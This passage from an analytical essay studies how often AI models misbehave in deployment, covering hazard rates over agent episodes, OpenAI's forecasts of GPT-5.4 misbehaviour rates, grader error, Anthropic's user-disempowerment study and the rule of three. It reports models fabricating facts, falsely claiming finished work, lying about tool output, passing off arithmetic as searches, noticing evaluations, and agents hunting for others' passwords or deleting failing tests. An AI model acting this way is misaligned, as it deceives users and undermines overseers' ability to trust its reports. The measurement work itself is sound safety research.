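METR's 50% and 80% horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to a constant hazard given the noise. The fit was much worse for Claude Opus 4.5. On METR's original set of tasks, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, a ratio of about 0.09. With a constant hazard, the 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes, and the model would have failed 6% of 27-minute tasks instead of 20%.

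By February 2026, Ord had changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve called the Weibull distribution:

**S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k)**

In this formula, k is the *shape* rather than a number of actions. It determines how the hazard changes over time, and s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. If k is 0.6, the hazard drops by about a quarter each time the elapsed time doubles.

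A shape of 0.6 implies a horizon ratio of 0.15, which explains only part of the gap for Opus 4.5. Ord had expected a lower shape for that model and was puzzled that Hamilton's estimate resembled those for other agents, though he notes the data for any one model are noisy. The choice of curve matters even more at high reliability. According to Ord, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's own curve does, and the data do not show which is right.

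### Differences in difficulty can look like a falling hazard

Ord's first paper already gave a reason to doubt this conclusion. Some tasks are harder per minute than others, so averaging across tasks makes the hazard appear to fall even if it is constant within each one.

Suppose that half of all tasks carry a 10% chance of failure per step and the other half carry 1%. The first step lowers the average success rate by 5.5%. After 20 steps, the agent is still succeeding at 12% of the hard tasks and 82% of the easy ones, so most of the runs that have not yet failed are on easy tasks. A twenty-first step therefore lowers the average success rate by only 2.2% in relative terms. The apparent hazard has more than halved, although the hazard for each kind of task has stayed the same.

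METR summarises its results with a log-logistic curve. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can produce exactly the same curve whenever the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less. For Opus 4.5 the ratio is 0.09, well within that range. A mixture of tasks with rising hazards can also produce the curve, so we cannot infer from the ratio how the hazard changes during a task.

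Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard is constant, falling or rising. If a task of length t has a constant hazard λ, the chance that two independent runs both succeed is e^(−λt) × e^(−λt), or e^(−2λt). That is also the chance of succeeding once at a task of the same kind that is twice as long. The length at which an agent succeeds twice in a row half the time should therefore be half its ordinary 50% horizon. The same holds for a mixture of easy and hard tasks if the mixture is the same at every length. A falling hazard would make the two-run horizon shorter than half, and a rising one would make it longer.

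Zhao applied this test to METR's records of individual runs. No model's results clearly indicated a falling hazard. For the five frontier models in the first version of METR's data, comparisons between runs from different batches all indicated a rising hazard. In the newer version, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Zhao also cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, who found that the 50% horizon for succeeding in all four of four runs was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than for one run. A constant hazard would make it four times shorter.

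These results don't establish that the hazard rises. Human time may be a poor measure of how hard a task is for an agent. In the extreme case, an agent would always solve some tasks and never solve others of the same length. Two runs of the same task would then both succeed as often as a single run does, and the test would wrongly indicate a steeply rising hazard. The test also assumes that difficulty per minute is unrelated to length, but Hamilton (2026) points to a strong correlation between task difficulty and length. Finally, the test treats a long task as a short one that continues for longer, which METR's data cannot confirm because each task has only one length.

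*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also says that the hazard rises from step to step, but its projections do not support this. It projects a 42% success rate over eight steps from a reliability of 0.61 per step, although 0.61⁸ is about 2%. Its projected success rates also level off, falling only from 30% at 30 steps to 24% at 100, as they would if the hazard fell.

Whether the hazard rises or falls during an episode matters when testers use short episodes to predict long ones. Suppose testers measure a rare behaviour in episodes of 30 actions and users run episodes of 300. The table applies the Weibull formula to actions instead of minutes, using three shapes: Hamilton's typical value for agents, 1 (a constant hazard), and 1.6, which is close to what the four-run result implies in Zhao's model.

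| Shape | Hazard during the episode | Chance in 300 actions compared with 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Falls | 4 times as high |
| 1 | Constant | 10 times as high |
| 1.6 | Rises | 40 times as high |

All three shapes come from models of task failure, which is only a proxy for misbehaviour. An agent that deletes a failing test may count as a success, while one that stops because it lacks permission may count as a failure. Task failure also describes the whole task, whereas a harmful action happens at a particular step and can happen again. Misbehaviour could become more likely during an episode even if task failure became less likely.

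A better test would record the step at which each event occurs. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a method that could do this. Its episodes last up to 20 steps, and the event is a "claim", which ends the episode. For each step, the researchers estimate the chance of a claim among the agents that have not yet made one. Their statistical model has a separate term for every step, so the chance can rise or fall in any pattern. If the event were misbehaviour instead, the same method would measure how q changes from step to step. This would take a great many episodes, because an event with a one-in-a-million chance per action would hardly ever occur within 20 steps.

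### What changes the chance during an episode

An obstacle can make an unusual action useful. An agent whose login fails might look for someone else's password, which it would have no reason to do if it had all the access it needed. Such obstacles are common in Claude Code. According to Anthropic's autonomy study, 12% of the times Claude stopped work on its own, it did so to request missing credentials, tokens or access, which is the safe response. For a behaviour such as using a password without permission, most of the real chances for it to occur probably come when an agent is blocked in this way.

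An agent that meets an obstacle often tries again, and each attempt is another chance for a rare behaviour to occur. If each attempt had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to a forbidden workaround, the chance of at least one in 50 attempts would be 4.9%. The real figure could be higher or lower because the attempts are not independent. The model usually reads the record of its earlier attempts before making the next one, and a long list of failures may make it more likely to try something different.

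Early mistakes can carry forward in the same way. If an agent wrongly concludes that a folder contains only temporary files, it may delete them one after another, and no single deletion will look unusual given what the agent has written so far. Ord took the good fit of his original model as a sign that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. That evidence was indirect, and it is weaker now that he no longer assumes a constant hazard.

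Agents recover from errors in many cases, at least with a person's help. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions with errors, failed tests or repeated attempts. Users with at least intermediate expertise in the task achieved partial success or better in about 80% of these sessions, and novices in 60%. Under a stricter measure, which requires firm evidence such as passing tests, the rates were only 15% for experts and 4% for novices. The figures don't distinguish the model's own corrections from the user's.

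People can end or redirect an episode before the chance of a rare behaviour accumulates further. In the autonomy study, new users interrupted Claude in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also let Claude act without asking for approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But people seem to supervise complex work less closely. On the API, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% for highly complex ones, and Anthropic regards both figures as upper limits.

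When automatic checks can block an agent's actions, event counts must distinguish attempted actions from completed ones. In August 2026, the monitor on Anthropic's internal platform blocked about one decision in 47,000, or nearly 700 a day. Those decisions count as attempts but not as completed actions. The number of blocks also doesn't measure misbehaviour, since a monitor can stop harmless actions and miss harmful ones.

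If obstacles and retries make some episodes longer, the longest episodes may also have the highest q. Suppose again that 99% of 10 million daily episodes have 10 actions and 1% have 3,000, but that q is one in ten million in the short episodes and one in 100,000 in the long ones. The short episodes produce about 10 events a day and the long ones 3,000. A researcher who multiplied the total number of actions by an average q that weighted every episode equally would predict only 79 events a day. The average has to weight every action equally, as Anthropic's random sample of tool calls does. Each call in that sample is 300 times as likely to come from a particular episode with 3,000 calls as from a particular episode with 10.

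## Misbehaviour rates measured in real traffic and the daily counts they imply

A sample in which every response is equally likely to be chosen gives the average p needed to calculate expected counts. OpenAI's study of simulated deployment used such samples from ChatGPT. After the company released GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026, Williams and colleagues found that the model presented information as true, contrary to its own written reasoning, in about 3 responses per 1,000. In about 2 per 100,000, its reasoning included a statement that it was being tested.

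### How the researchers replayed conversations

The researchers take conversations that people had with an older model and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, checks whether that reply shows a particular kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast rate. Once the new model is in use, the researchers run the same graders on its real replies and compare the two rates.

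About 700,000 of the 1.3 million conversations date from 12 to 26 March 2026, soon after the release of GPT-5.4. The rest come in roughly equal parts from the periods when GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were in use. The simulation stops after one reply, so it does not show how a user would have reacted or what the model would have written next. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments.

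Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern sensitive or disallowed content, such as help with violence or replies that encourage a user's delusions. The other nine mostly concern honesty, and for these the grader also reads the model's reasoning, because several definitions depend on it. "Fabricated facts", for example, covers only information that the model presents as true after indicating in its reasoning that it is not, so an ordinary factual error doesn't count.

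An automated audit also searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the list. One of these was *calculator hacking*, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as though it had run a search. The researchers first found this in real traffic, but their audit of simulated conversations would have revealed it before release.

### Rates for GPT-5.4

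The table gives half of the 20 rates. Multiplying a rate per 100,000 by 10,000 converts it to events per billion responses.

| Behaviour | What the grader looks for | Rate per 100,000 responses | Events per billion responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | Information presented as true against the model's own reasoning | 322.3 | 3,223,000 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | A false claim to have finished the task or answered the question | 259.1 | 2,591,000 |
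| Concealing uncertainty | Uncertain or incomplete information presented as certain or complete | 246.8 | 2,468,000 |
| Lying about tools | Misstated tool output or invented results | 206.8 | 2,068,000 |
| Sexual content | Disallowed sexual content | 110.2 | 1,102,000 |
| Calculator hacking | Arithmetic in the browser tool, passed off as a search | 35.2 | 352,000 |
| Emotional reliance | Encouragement of harmful dependency on the model | 32.1 | 321,000 |
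| Mental health | Replies that reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 5.2 | 52,000 |
| Self-harm content | Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 3.7 | 37,000 |
| Evaluation awareness | A statement in the reasoning that the model is in an evaluation | 2.2 | 22,000 |

The 20 rates add up to 1,444 per 100,000 responses. One response can fall into several categories, so at most 1.4% of responses had any of the listed problems. Even the rarest behaviour, evaluation awareness, appears about once in 45,000 responses, which is 22,000 times as often as a behaviour that appears once in a billion responses.

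Chance affects the small rates most. If the evaluation-awareness rate comes from all 700,000 or so GPT-5.4 conversations, with one graded response in each, the grader flagged about 15 responses. The usual 95% interval for a count of 15 would put the rate between 1.2 and 3.5 per 100,000. For fabricated facts, the same sample would contain about 2,250 flagged responses, with a margin of only 4% of the rate either way.

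### Why the rates don't apply to all ChatGPT traffic

Multiplying these rates by the reference day's 2.5 billion responses would give 8 million fabrications and 55,000 cases of evaluation awareness a day. These figures are unreliable because the rates cover only part of the traffic. Besides the exclusions described earlier, such as business accounts and conversations with file attachments, Williams and colleagues left out OpenAI's employees, the API, and the programming agent Codex. The model has different opportunities to misbehave when a person uploads a contract for a summary or a company runs a customer-service program through the API.

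The restriction to Thinking models matters even more. OpenAI has not published the share of ChatGPT responses that come from these models. If it were a tenth, a figure chosen only for illustration, the reference day would include 250 million such responses and about 806,000 fabrications. Models that answer without writing out their reasoning can also make up facts, but the definition used here doesn't cover those cases because it requires the reasoning to contradict the answer. To count them, researchers would need a new definition and a new measurement.

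The rates also change while the same model is in use. For about half the categories, they varied more from week to week within one deployment than between one model and the next. The largest changes, however, came with a new model. Some of the weekly variation may reflect OpenAI's edits to the instructions that ChatGPT receives with each conversation, and some may reflect changes in what people ask. A rate from two weeks in March is therefore a weak basis for estimating a daily count in October, even for the same model and users.

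### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI reports that the median forecast across the releases was off by a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurs 100,000 times per billion responses, a forecast with that error would be either about 67,000 or 150,000. That is accurate enough for many purposes, since the volume of traffic is also uncertain by about a factor of two.

The simulation was also good at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. The researchers compared it with "Challenging Prompts", OpenAI's existing test set of real prompts that caused earlier models to misbehave. Among the 13 disallowed-content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 and Challenging Prompts in 7.

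Those 13 cases come from three releases, and only four involve GPT-5.4. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were for extremist content, where every model had a failure rate of zero on the tests, so the tests predicted no change. Without the extremism cases, the simulation scores 9 of 10 and Challenging Prompts 7 of 10, a much smaller advantage. The three extremism cases still count in the simulation's favour, because it detected changes in a behaviour that the older tests could not measure.

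A developer could also assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than this assumption. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed number of events, and the simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories but not on average. The p-value was 0.66, which means that if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three. An earlier version of the analysis gave a p-value of 0.20 because the researchers had miscopied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7.

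| Rate per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which the assumption of no change would have missed. But it predicted that fabricated facts would halve, when they became somewhat more common. These two results nearly cancel out in the overall score.

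When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate than assuming no change in 8 of 11 categories. It was more accurate in only three of the other nine, where the rate changed less. The simulation therefore did better on the changes that matter most, but before a release nobody knows which categories those will be. A developer who sees a forecast of a large fall in fabrication can't tell whether it resembles the forecast for lying about tools or the one for fabricated facts.

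The forecast was least accurate for calculator hacking. The predicted rate of 1.7 per 100,000 responses was too low by a factor of 21, so a developer would have expected 17,000 cases per billion responses and seen 352,000. Using the previous model's rate as the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of only about three. OpenAI describes the method's largest errors as roughly tenfold, but this one was about twice that.

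To find the cause of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the users, messages and model matched real use, any remaining difference had to come from the simulation or from chance. Most of the largest errors appeared in this comparison. The researchers had generated the replies with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT, which they say they have since fixed. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the simulated environment had been perfect, but they have not yet confirmed this with a new release.

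GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned a test of its alignment in about 18 per 100,000 real responses but only 7 per 100,000 simulated ones. A reply in a forum discussion of the work by Williams and colleagues suggests that this gap arises because models become suspicious when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly. If so, a replay without these surprises would underestimate the rate of any behaviour they provoke.

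For agents, the researchers tried using another language model to imitate the tools. They replayed episodes from OpenAI employees' use of Codex and asked a model to pick the real ending from a pair containing one real and one simulated ending. With a basic tool simulator, the model chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. When the simulator also had the original episode, the matching version of the code, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services, this rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing. Misbehaviour rates in replays of GPT-5.4 were also close to the real ones. But the test covered only one company's staff and a subset of episodes where the full state of the code was available, so it doesn't provide a rate for agents in general.

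### Using public conversations instead

Researchers outside OpenAI cannot sample its private traffic, but they could instead use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT models in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5 models to forecast how often the models would misbehave. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

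An average error of a factor of 2.44 seems small for conversations that were two or three years out of date. With that error, a true rate of 100,000 events per billion would be estimated as 41,000 or 244,000, which is still the right order of magnitude. However, WildChat is a poor guide to behaviours that depend on tools. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, a companion post on the same method, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report errors about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely connected with agents, including lying about tools and calculator hacking. About two thirds of their WildChat conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting.

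The factor of 37 is hard to reconcile with the post's average error of 3.6-fold across eight misalignment categories, including the six agent-related ones. The two figures may use different kinds of average, with a few near-zero rates dominating the larger one. The direction is still plausible, since a short chat from 2023 rarely gives a model any work to misrepresent.

Outsiders also can't read the full reasoning of OpenAI's models. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for the misalignment categories rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. This is presumably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the reasoning behind it was confident.

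### How rare a behaviour the method can measure

OpenAI's stated floor of 1 in 200,000 messages is 0.5 per 100,000, or 5,000 events per billion responses. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 responses contains one event on average, so forecasts near the floor depend on whether the sample happens to include zero, one or two. According to Williams and colleagues, extremist content increased 18-fold between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, but from only 0.1 per 100,000, well below the floor. One or two more events in the GPT-5 sample could have greatly reduced that factor.

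The threshold for noticing a new kind of misbehaviour is higher. The researchers assumed that their audit would reliably recognise a new type only if the sample contained at least ten examples of it. Allowing for up to ten unknown types, they calculated that 700,000 responses would be enough to catch any type more common than about 2.9 per 100,000. They found no new type in GPT-5.4's traffic, but one could still have occurred up to about 28,600 times per billion responses. The rate could be even higher if the audit sometimes needs more than ten examples to recognise a new type.

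### When the grader makes mistakes

Graders make two kinds of mistake. They miss some real cases, and they flag some innocent responses. Let θ be the true rate, r the share of real cases that the grader catches (its *recall*), and f the share of innocent responses that it wrongly flags (its *false-positive rate*). The rate that the grader reports is then

**measured rate = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)**

This relation is standard in testing populations for disease, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that grade other models.

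Suppose a behaviour really occurs in 2 responses per 100,000. The grader catches every case but also flags one innocent response in 100,000. The measured rate is

2 + 1 = 3 per 100,000,

which is half as much again as the truth. Per billion responses, that means 30,000 reported events when only 20,000 took place. A grader that makes one mistake in 100,000 innocent responses sounds excellent, and for fabricated facts, at 322.3 per 100,000, the same mistakes would add only 0.3%. For evaluation awareness, at 2.2 per 100,000, they would account for nearly half of everything the grader flagged.

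The relative error grows as f ÷ θ, so it increases without limit as a behaviour becomes rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives an example at a higher rate, in which 0.1% of items break a rule, the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, and about half of its flags are therefore false. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also finds that a grader's mistakes make low rates appear higher and high rates appear lower.

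If researchers know r and f, they can solve the equation for the true rate:

**θ = (measured rate − f) ÷ (r − f)**

If the measured rate is 3 per 100,000, f is 1 per 100,000 and recall is perfect, this recovers the true rate of 2 per 100,000. Estimating f is difficult because people would have to read 100,000 innocent responses, on average, to find one false flag. If they know only that f is between 0 and 2 per 100,000, the true rate could be anything from 1 to 3 per 100,000.

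Reading only the flagged responses takes far less work. If the grader flags 15 responses, one person can read them in an afternoon and discard the false positives. But this doesn't find the cases the grader missed, which can be numerous. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines automatic graders for agents that handle transactions, and calculates that when such a grader reports a defect rate of 10%, the true rate could be 29% to 56%. If the grader flags nothing, the formula cannot recover the true rate.

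The two kinds of mistake can also cancel out. If a grader misses half of the real cases in the example above but flags one innocent response in 100,000, the measured rate is still the correct 2 per 100,000, even though half of the flags are wrong.

Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had already validated for its published safety reports, but they acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect. Their results suggest how uncertain the measured rate of a rare behaviour can be. One grader flagged evaluation awareness in 10.3 of every 100,000 real GPT-5.2 responses, while a separate monitor, with a slightly different definition and perhaps a different sample, flagged it in about 18. These rates imply 103,000 and about 180,000 events per billion responses, respectively.

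A good forecast doesn't prove that the grader is accurate, either. The same grader checks both the simulated and the real replies, so if it wrongly flags a constant share of them, both rates rise and look more alike. The median error of 1.5 measures how well the simulation predicts the grader's results on real replies, without showing how close either rate is to the true one.

### Signs of distress and poor replies

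OpenAI's mental health figures from October 2025 describe the state of the user, so estimating the number of model failures also requires the probability of a poor reply. The number of people in the table is based on the 700 million weekly users of July 2025.

| Signs reported by OpenAI | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages | Messages per billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 490,000 | 0.01% | 100,000 |
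| Suicidal planning or intent (users); suicidal ideation or intent (messages) | 0.15% | 1,050,000 | 0.05% | 500,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,050,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |

Dividing a weekly count of people by seven doesn't give a daily count, because someone who uses ChatGPT every day would be in all seven daily totals. The groups also overlap, so adding them would count some people two or three times.

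For poor replies, the calculation has two probabilities:

**expected poor replies = messages × share that show signs × share of those that get a poor reply**

If 1% of replies to messages with signs of psychosis or mania were unsatisfactory, there would be 1,000 such replies per billion total messages, and at 10% there would be 10,000. OpenAI does not give the actual percentage for ordinary traffic. It estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65%, but that could mean a drop from 30% to 10.5% or from 3% to about 1%.

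OpenAI built the difficult test conversations around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal replies, so the updated model's 8% failure rate on them doesn't give the missing share.

Dividing the deployment study's rates by the shares of messages that show signs of each problem can give impossible failure rates. For emotional reliance the result is 32.1 ÷ 30, or 107%, and a probability cannot exceed 100%. For psychosis or mania, GPT-5.4 reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs in 5.2 per 100,000 responses, and 10 per 100,000 messages showed signs of either condition, which would imply that the model failed in 52% of such cases.

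These results are absurd because the two sets of figures aren't comparable. The message shares date from 2025 and cover ChatGPT generally, whereas the failure rates come from one Thinking model in March 2026. The definitions also differ. The mental health grader also flags replies that reinforce paranoid beliefs, which need not involve psychosis or mania, and a model can encourage dependency even when the user's message shows no unusual attachment. The 7% quotient for self-harm looks believable but is no more trustworthy, because it comes from the same mismatched sources.

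Both probabilities are also hard to measure. If real cases make up 1 in 10,000 messages, a detector that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 ordinary messages would produce ten false alarms for every real case. OpenAI compares this problem to testing for rare diseases, and accepts some false positives to avoid missing too many people in distress. It warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. Judging the replies is difficult too. When clinicians rated the same replies as desirable or undesirable, they agreed in only 71% to 77% of cases.

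### Conversations that could disempower the user

Anthropic has measured what share of conversations with its chatbot Claude could "disempower" users by distorting their beliefs, replacing their own value judgements, or leading them to act against their values. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1,499,397 randomly chosen consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025.

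A small model first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233 conversations. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. The potential for reality distortion was severe if, for instance, Claude confirmed a delusion about a government plot. The rating was severe for value judgements if a user systematically handed moral decisions to Claude, and for actions if a user systematically handed over many practical decisions.

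| Pattern | Share of conversations | Per 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% (1 in 1,300) | 76,000 |
| Severe value judgement distortion potential | 1 in 2,100 | 48,000 |
| Severe action distortion potential | 1 in 6,000 | 17,000 |
| Signs of actual reality distortion | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs of actual action distortion | 0.018% | 18,000 |

The researchers calculated the figure of 76,000 for an imaginary chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, a volume they consider conservative given how many people use ChatGPT. The 0.076% rate is per conversation, so multiplying it by 2.5 billion responses would wrongly count each conversation once for every reply in it. Many of the severe cases ran to dozens or hundreds of exchanges.

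The first three rows measure the potential for harm, not actual harm. In an example from Anthropic, a user describes vague symptoms and Claude confirms, without caveats, that the person has a rare disease. This counts as severe even if the user then sees a doctor and learns the truth. The last two rows come closer to measuring harm, because they require signs in the conversation that the person adopted a false belief and acted on it, or regretted an action. For example, some users sent messages Claude had drafted and came back to say the words had not felt like their own.

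The researchers looked for such signs in conversations with either moderate or severe potential, so actual action distortion can be slightly more common than severe potential for it. They think the two rates are probably lower bounds, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may not return to the same conversation to say so.

False positives could still inflate these rates. Sharma and colleagues checked the graders for actual distortion against only a handful of known examples, and they note that a grader prone to false alarms would have produced many spurious detections. The earlier filtering reduces this risk by leaving far fewer innocent conversations to flag. Only about 0.9% of all conversations had moderate or severe action distortion potential, and the grader found signs of actual distortion in 2% of those. But if it wrongly flagged even 1% of the filtered conversations,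 half of its detections would be false.

The model may also confuse moderate cases with severe ones. The 0.076% represents about 1,140 conversations, so chance adds only a few per cent of uncertainty. However, moderate reality distortion potential is about five times as common as severe, at roughly 1 in 245 conversations. If the model rated one moderate case in ten as severe, those errors would add 0.041 percentage points, more than half of the published rate. On a test set of 50 conversations, the model chose the same level as a human in 74% of ratings and was within one level in 96%. The test set had extra severe cases, so it doesn't show how often the model confuses the two levels in ordinary traffic. The published rate may also miss some severe cases, because the first filter wrongly discarded about 12% of conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential in a separate check.

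The rate has also changed over time. In conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why. Claude may have changed, people may have become more willing to discuss personal problems with it, or different people may have been giving feedback.

Subject matter also limits how far the rates apply to other chatbots. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% for software development, which featured in about 40% of Claude conversations. Programming accounts for only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages. If all the severe reality distortion potential came from the 60% of Claude conversations that were not about software, the rate among those would be 0.127%. A chatbot with only 4% programming would then have a rate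 of about 0.12%, even if it behaved exactly like Claude. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 120,000 severe cases instead of 76,000.

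## What clean tests and training samples can rule out

A test with no failures sets an upper limit on p, but at ChatGPT's volume even a rate below that limit can produce many failures. If a million responses to randomly chosen messages contain no case of a behaviour, it could still occur up to 7,500 times on the reference day. Training adds some reassurance, because developers sample and score a model's outputs while they train it. But the training runs with published sizes used far fewer outputs than users receive in a day, so a rare behaviour may never appear during training.

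### The rule of three

By the earlier formula for independent draws, n responses in a row are free of a behaviour with probability of about e^(−np). The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

**e^(−np) = 0.05, so p = −ln 0.05 ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n**

The *rule of three* gets its name from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and for 50% it becomes 0.7.

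| Clean responses in the test | 95% upper limit on p | Events on the reference day at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 7.5 million |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 7,500 |
| 1 billion | 3 in a billion | 7.5 |
| 7.5 billion | 4 in ten billion | 1 |

Showing that a behaviour occurs less than once a day therefore takes 7.5 billion clean responses, or three reference days. Any product needs three days of its own traffic, so a company tool that gives 1,000 responses a day needs only 3,000 clean ones.

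The true number of events may be zero, so the limit should not be read as a forecast. The same problem arises in drug regulation. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that companies must apply the rule to some side effects that did not occur in trials and were found only after launch, which can make those side effects look more common than they are.

The rule also assumes that the testers would have noticed the behaviour. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that reports no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. For a language model, thoroughness depends on the grader's recall, r, and the limit rises to 3 ÷ (r × n). With a recall of one half, a million clean samples allow up to 15,000 events on the reference day.

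Repeating the same prompts weakens the result too. Suppose that one message in 10,000 always produces the behaviour and the rest never do. A tester who samples 1,000 messages and runs each 1,000 times collects a million responses, but has a 90% chance of missing every message that produces the behaviour. Running a million different messages once each would be practically certain to find it.

### Aircraft software and driverless cars

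Butler and Finelli worked out the same limit for aircraft computers in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is 10 billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait an average of 1,141,550 years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would be 114 years. By the rule of three, a test would have to run three times as long without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than this.

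Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely receive an input. If the software gets one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the same calculation gives 16 days of testing. A popular chatbot receives inputs far more often. To generate 7.5 billion test responses in three days, OpenAI would have needed as much computing capacity as it used to serve ChatGPT in July 2025. Butler and Finelli add that testers must decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

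Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how long software will keep working after a period without failures. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, they derived

**chance of t more hours without failure = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)**

where t₀ is the number of failure-free hours so far. After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%. For an even chance of lasting a billion hours, the software must already have run for a billion. With responses in place of hours, a clean test of one million gives a 0.04% chance that the next 2.5 billion will all be clean.

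An observer with good reasons to expect reliability can be more optimistic, but then most of the confidence comes from those reasons rather than from the testing. In one of their examples, a tester wants to conclude that the median time to the first failure is a million hours, but can test for only a thousand. To reach that conclusion, the tester must practically believe it before the test starts.

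Littlewood and Strigini still saw a purpose in such strict requirements. Civil aviation required fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flying hours. At one per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. The requirement is sensible for a fleet that size, even though no test before the first flight could show that an aircraft meets it.

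In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the rule to driverless cars. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars are at least as safe would take 275 million miles of driving without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

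Measuring a rate takes far more driving than putting a limit on it. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take the same cars 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. If an AI behaviour appears in one response per billion, measuring its rate with the same precision would take 96 billion responses, or 38 reference days.

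*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates rely on the Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This does not affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the exact formula for a clean run. The figure of 8.8 billion miles does rely on the bell curve, but the approximation is reasonable with 96 expected deaths.

### How many outputs a training run samples

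In reinforcement learning, a model answers the same question several times, and a program or another model scores the answers. An update then makes the high-scoring answers more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave the size of one such run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question:

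10,400 × 32 × 16 ≈ 5.3 million outputs.

DeepSeek generated 5.3 million outputs during training. It generated 8,192 at a time and split them into 16 batches, but it counts each batch as a separate step, so the total is not 16 times larger. The reference day has about 470 times as many responses. At that day's rate, ChatGPT would produce 5.3 million responses in three minutes.

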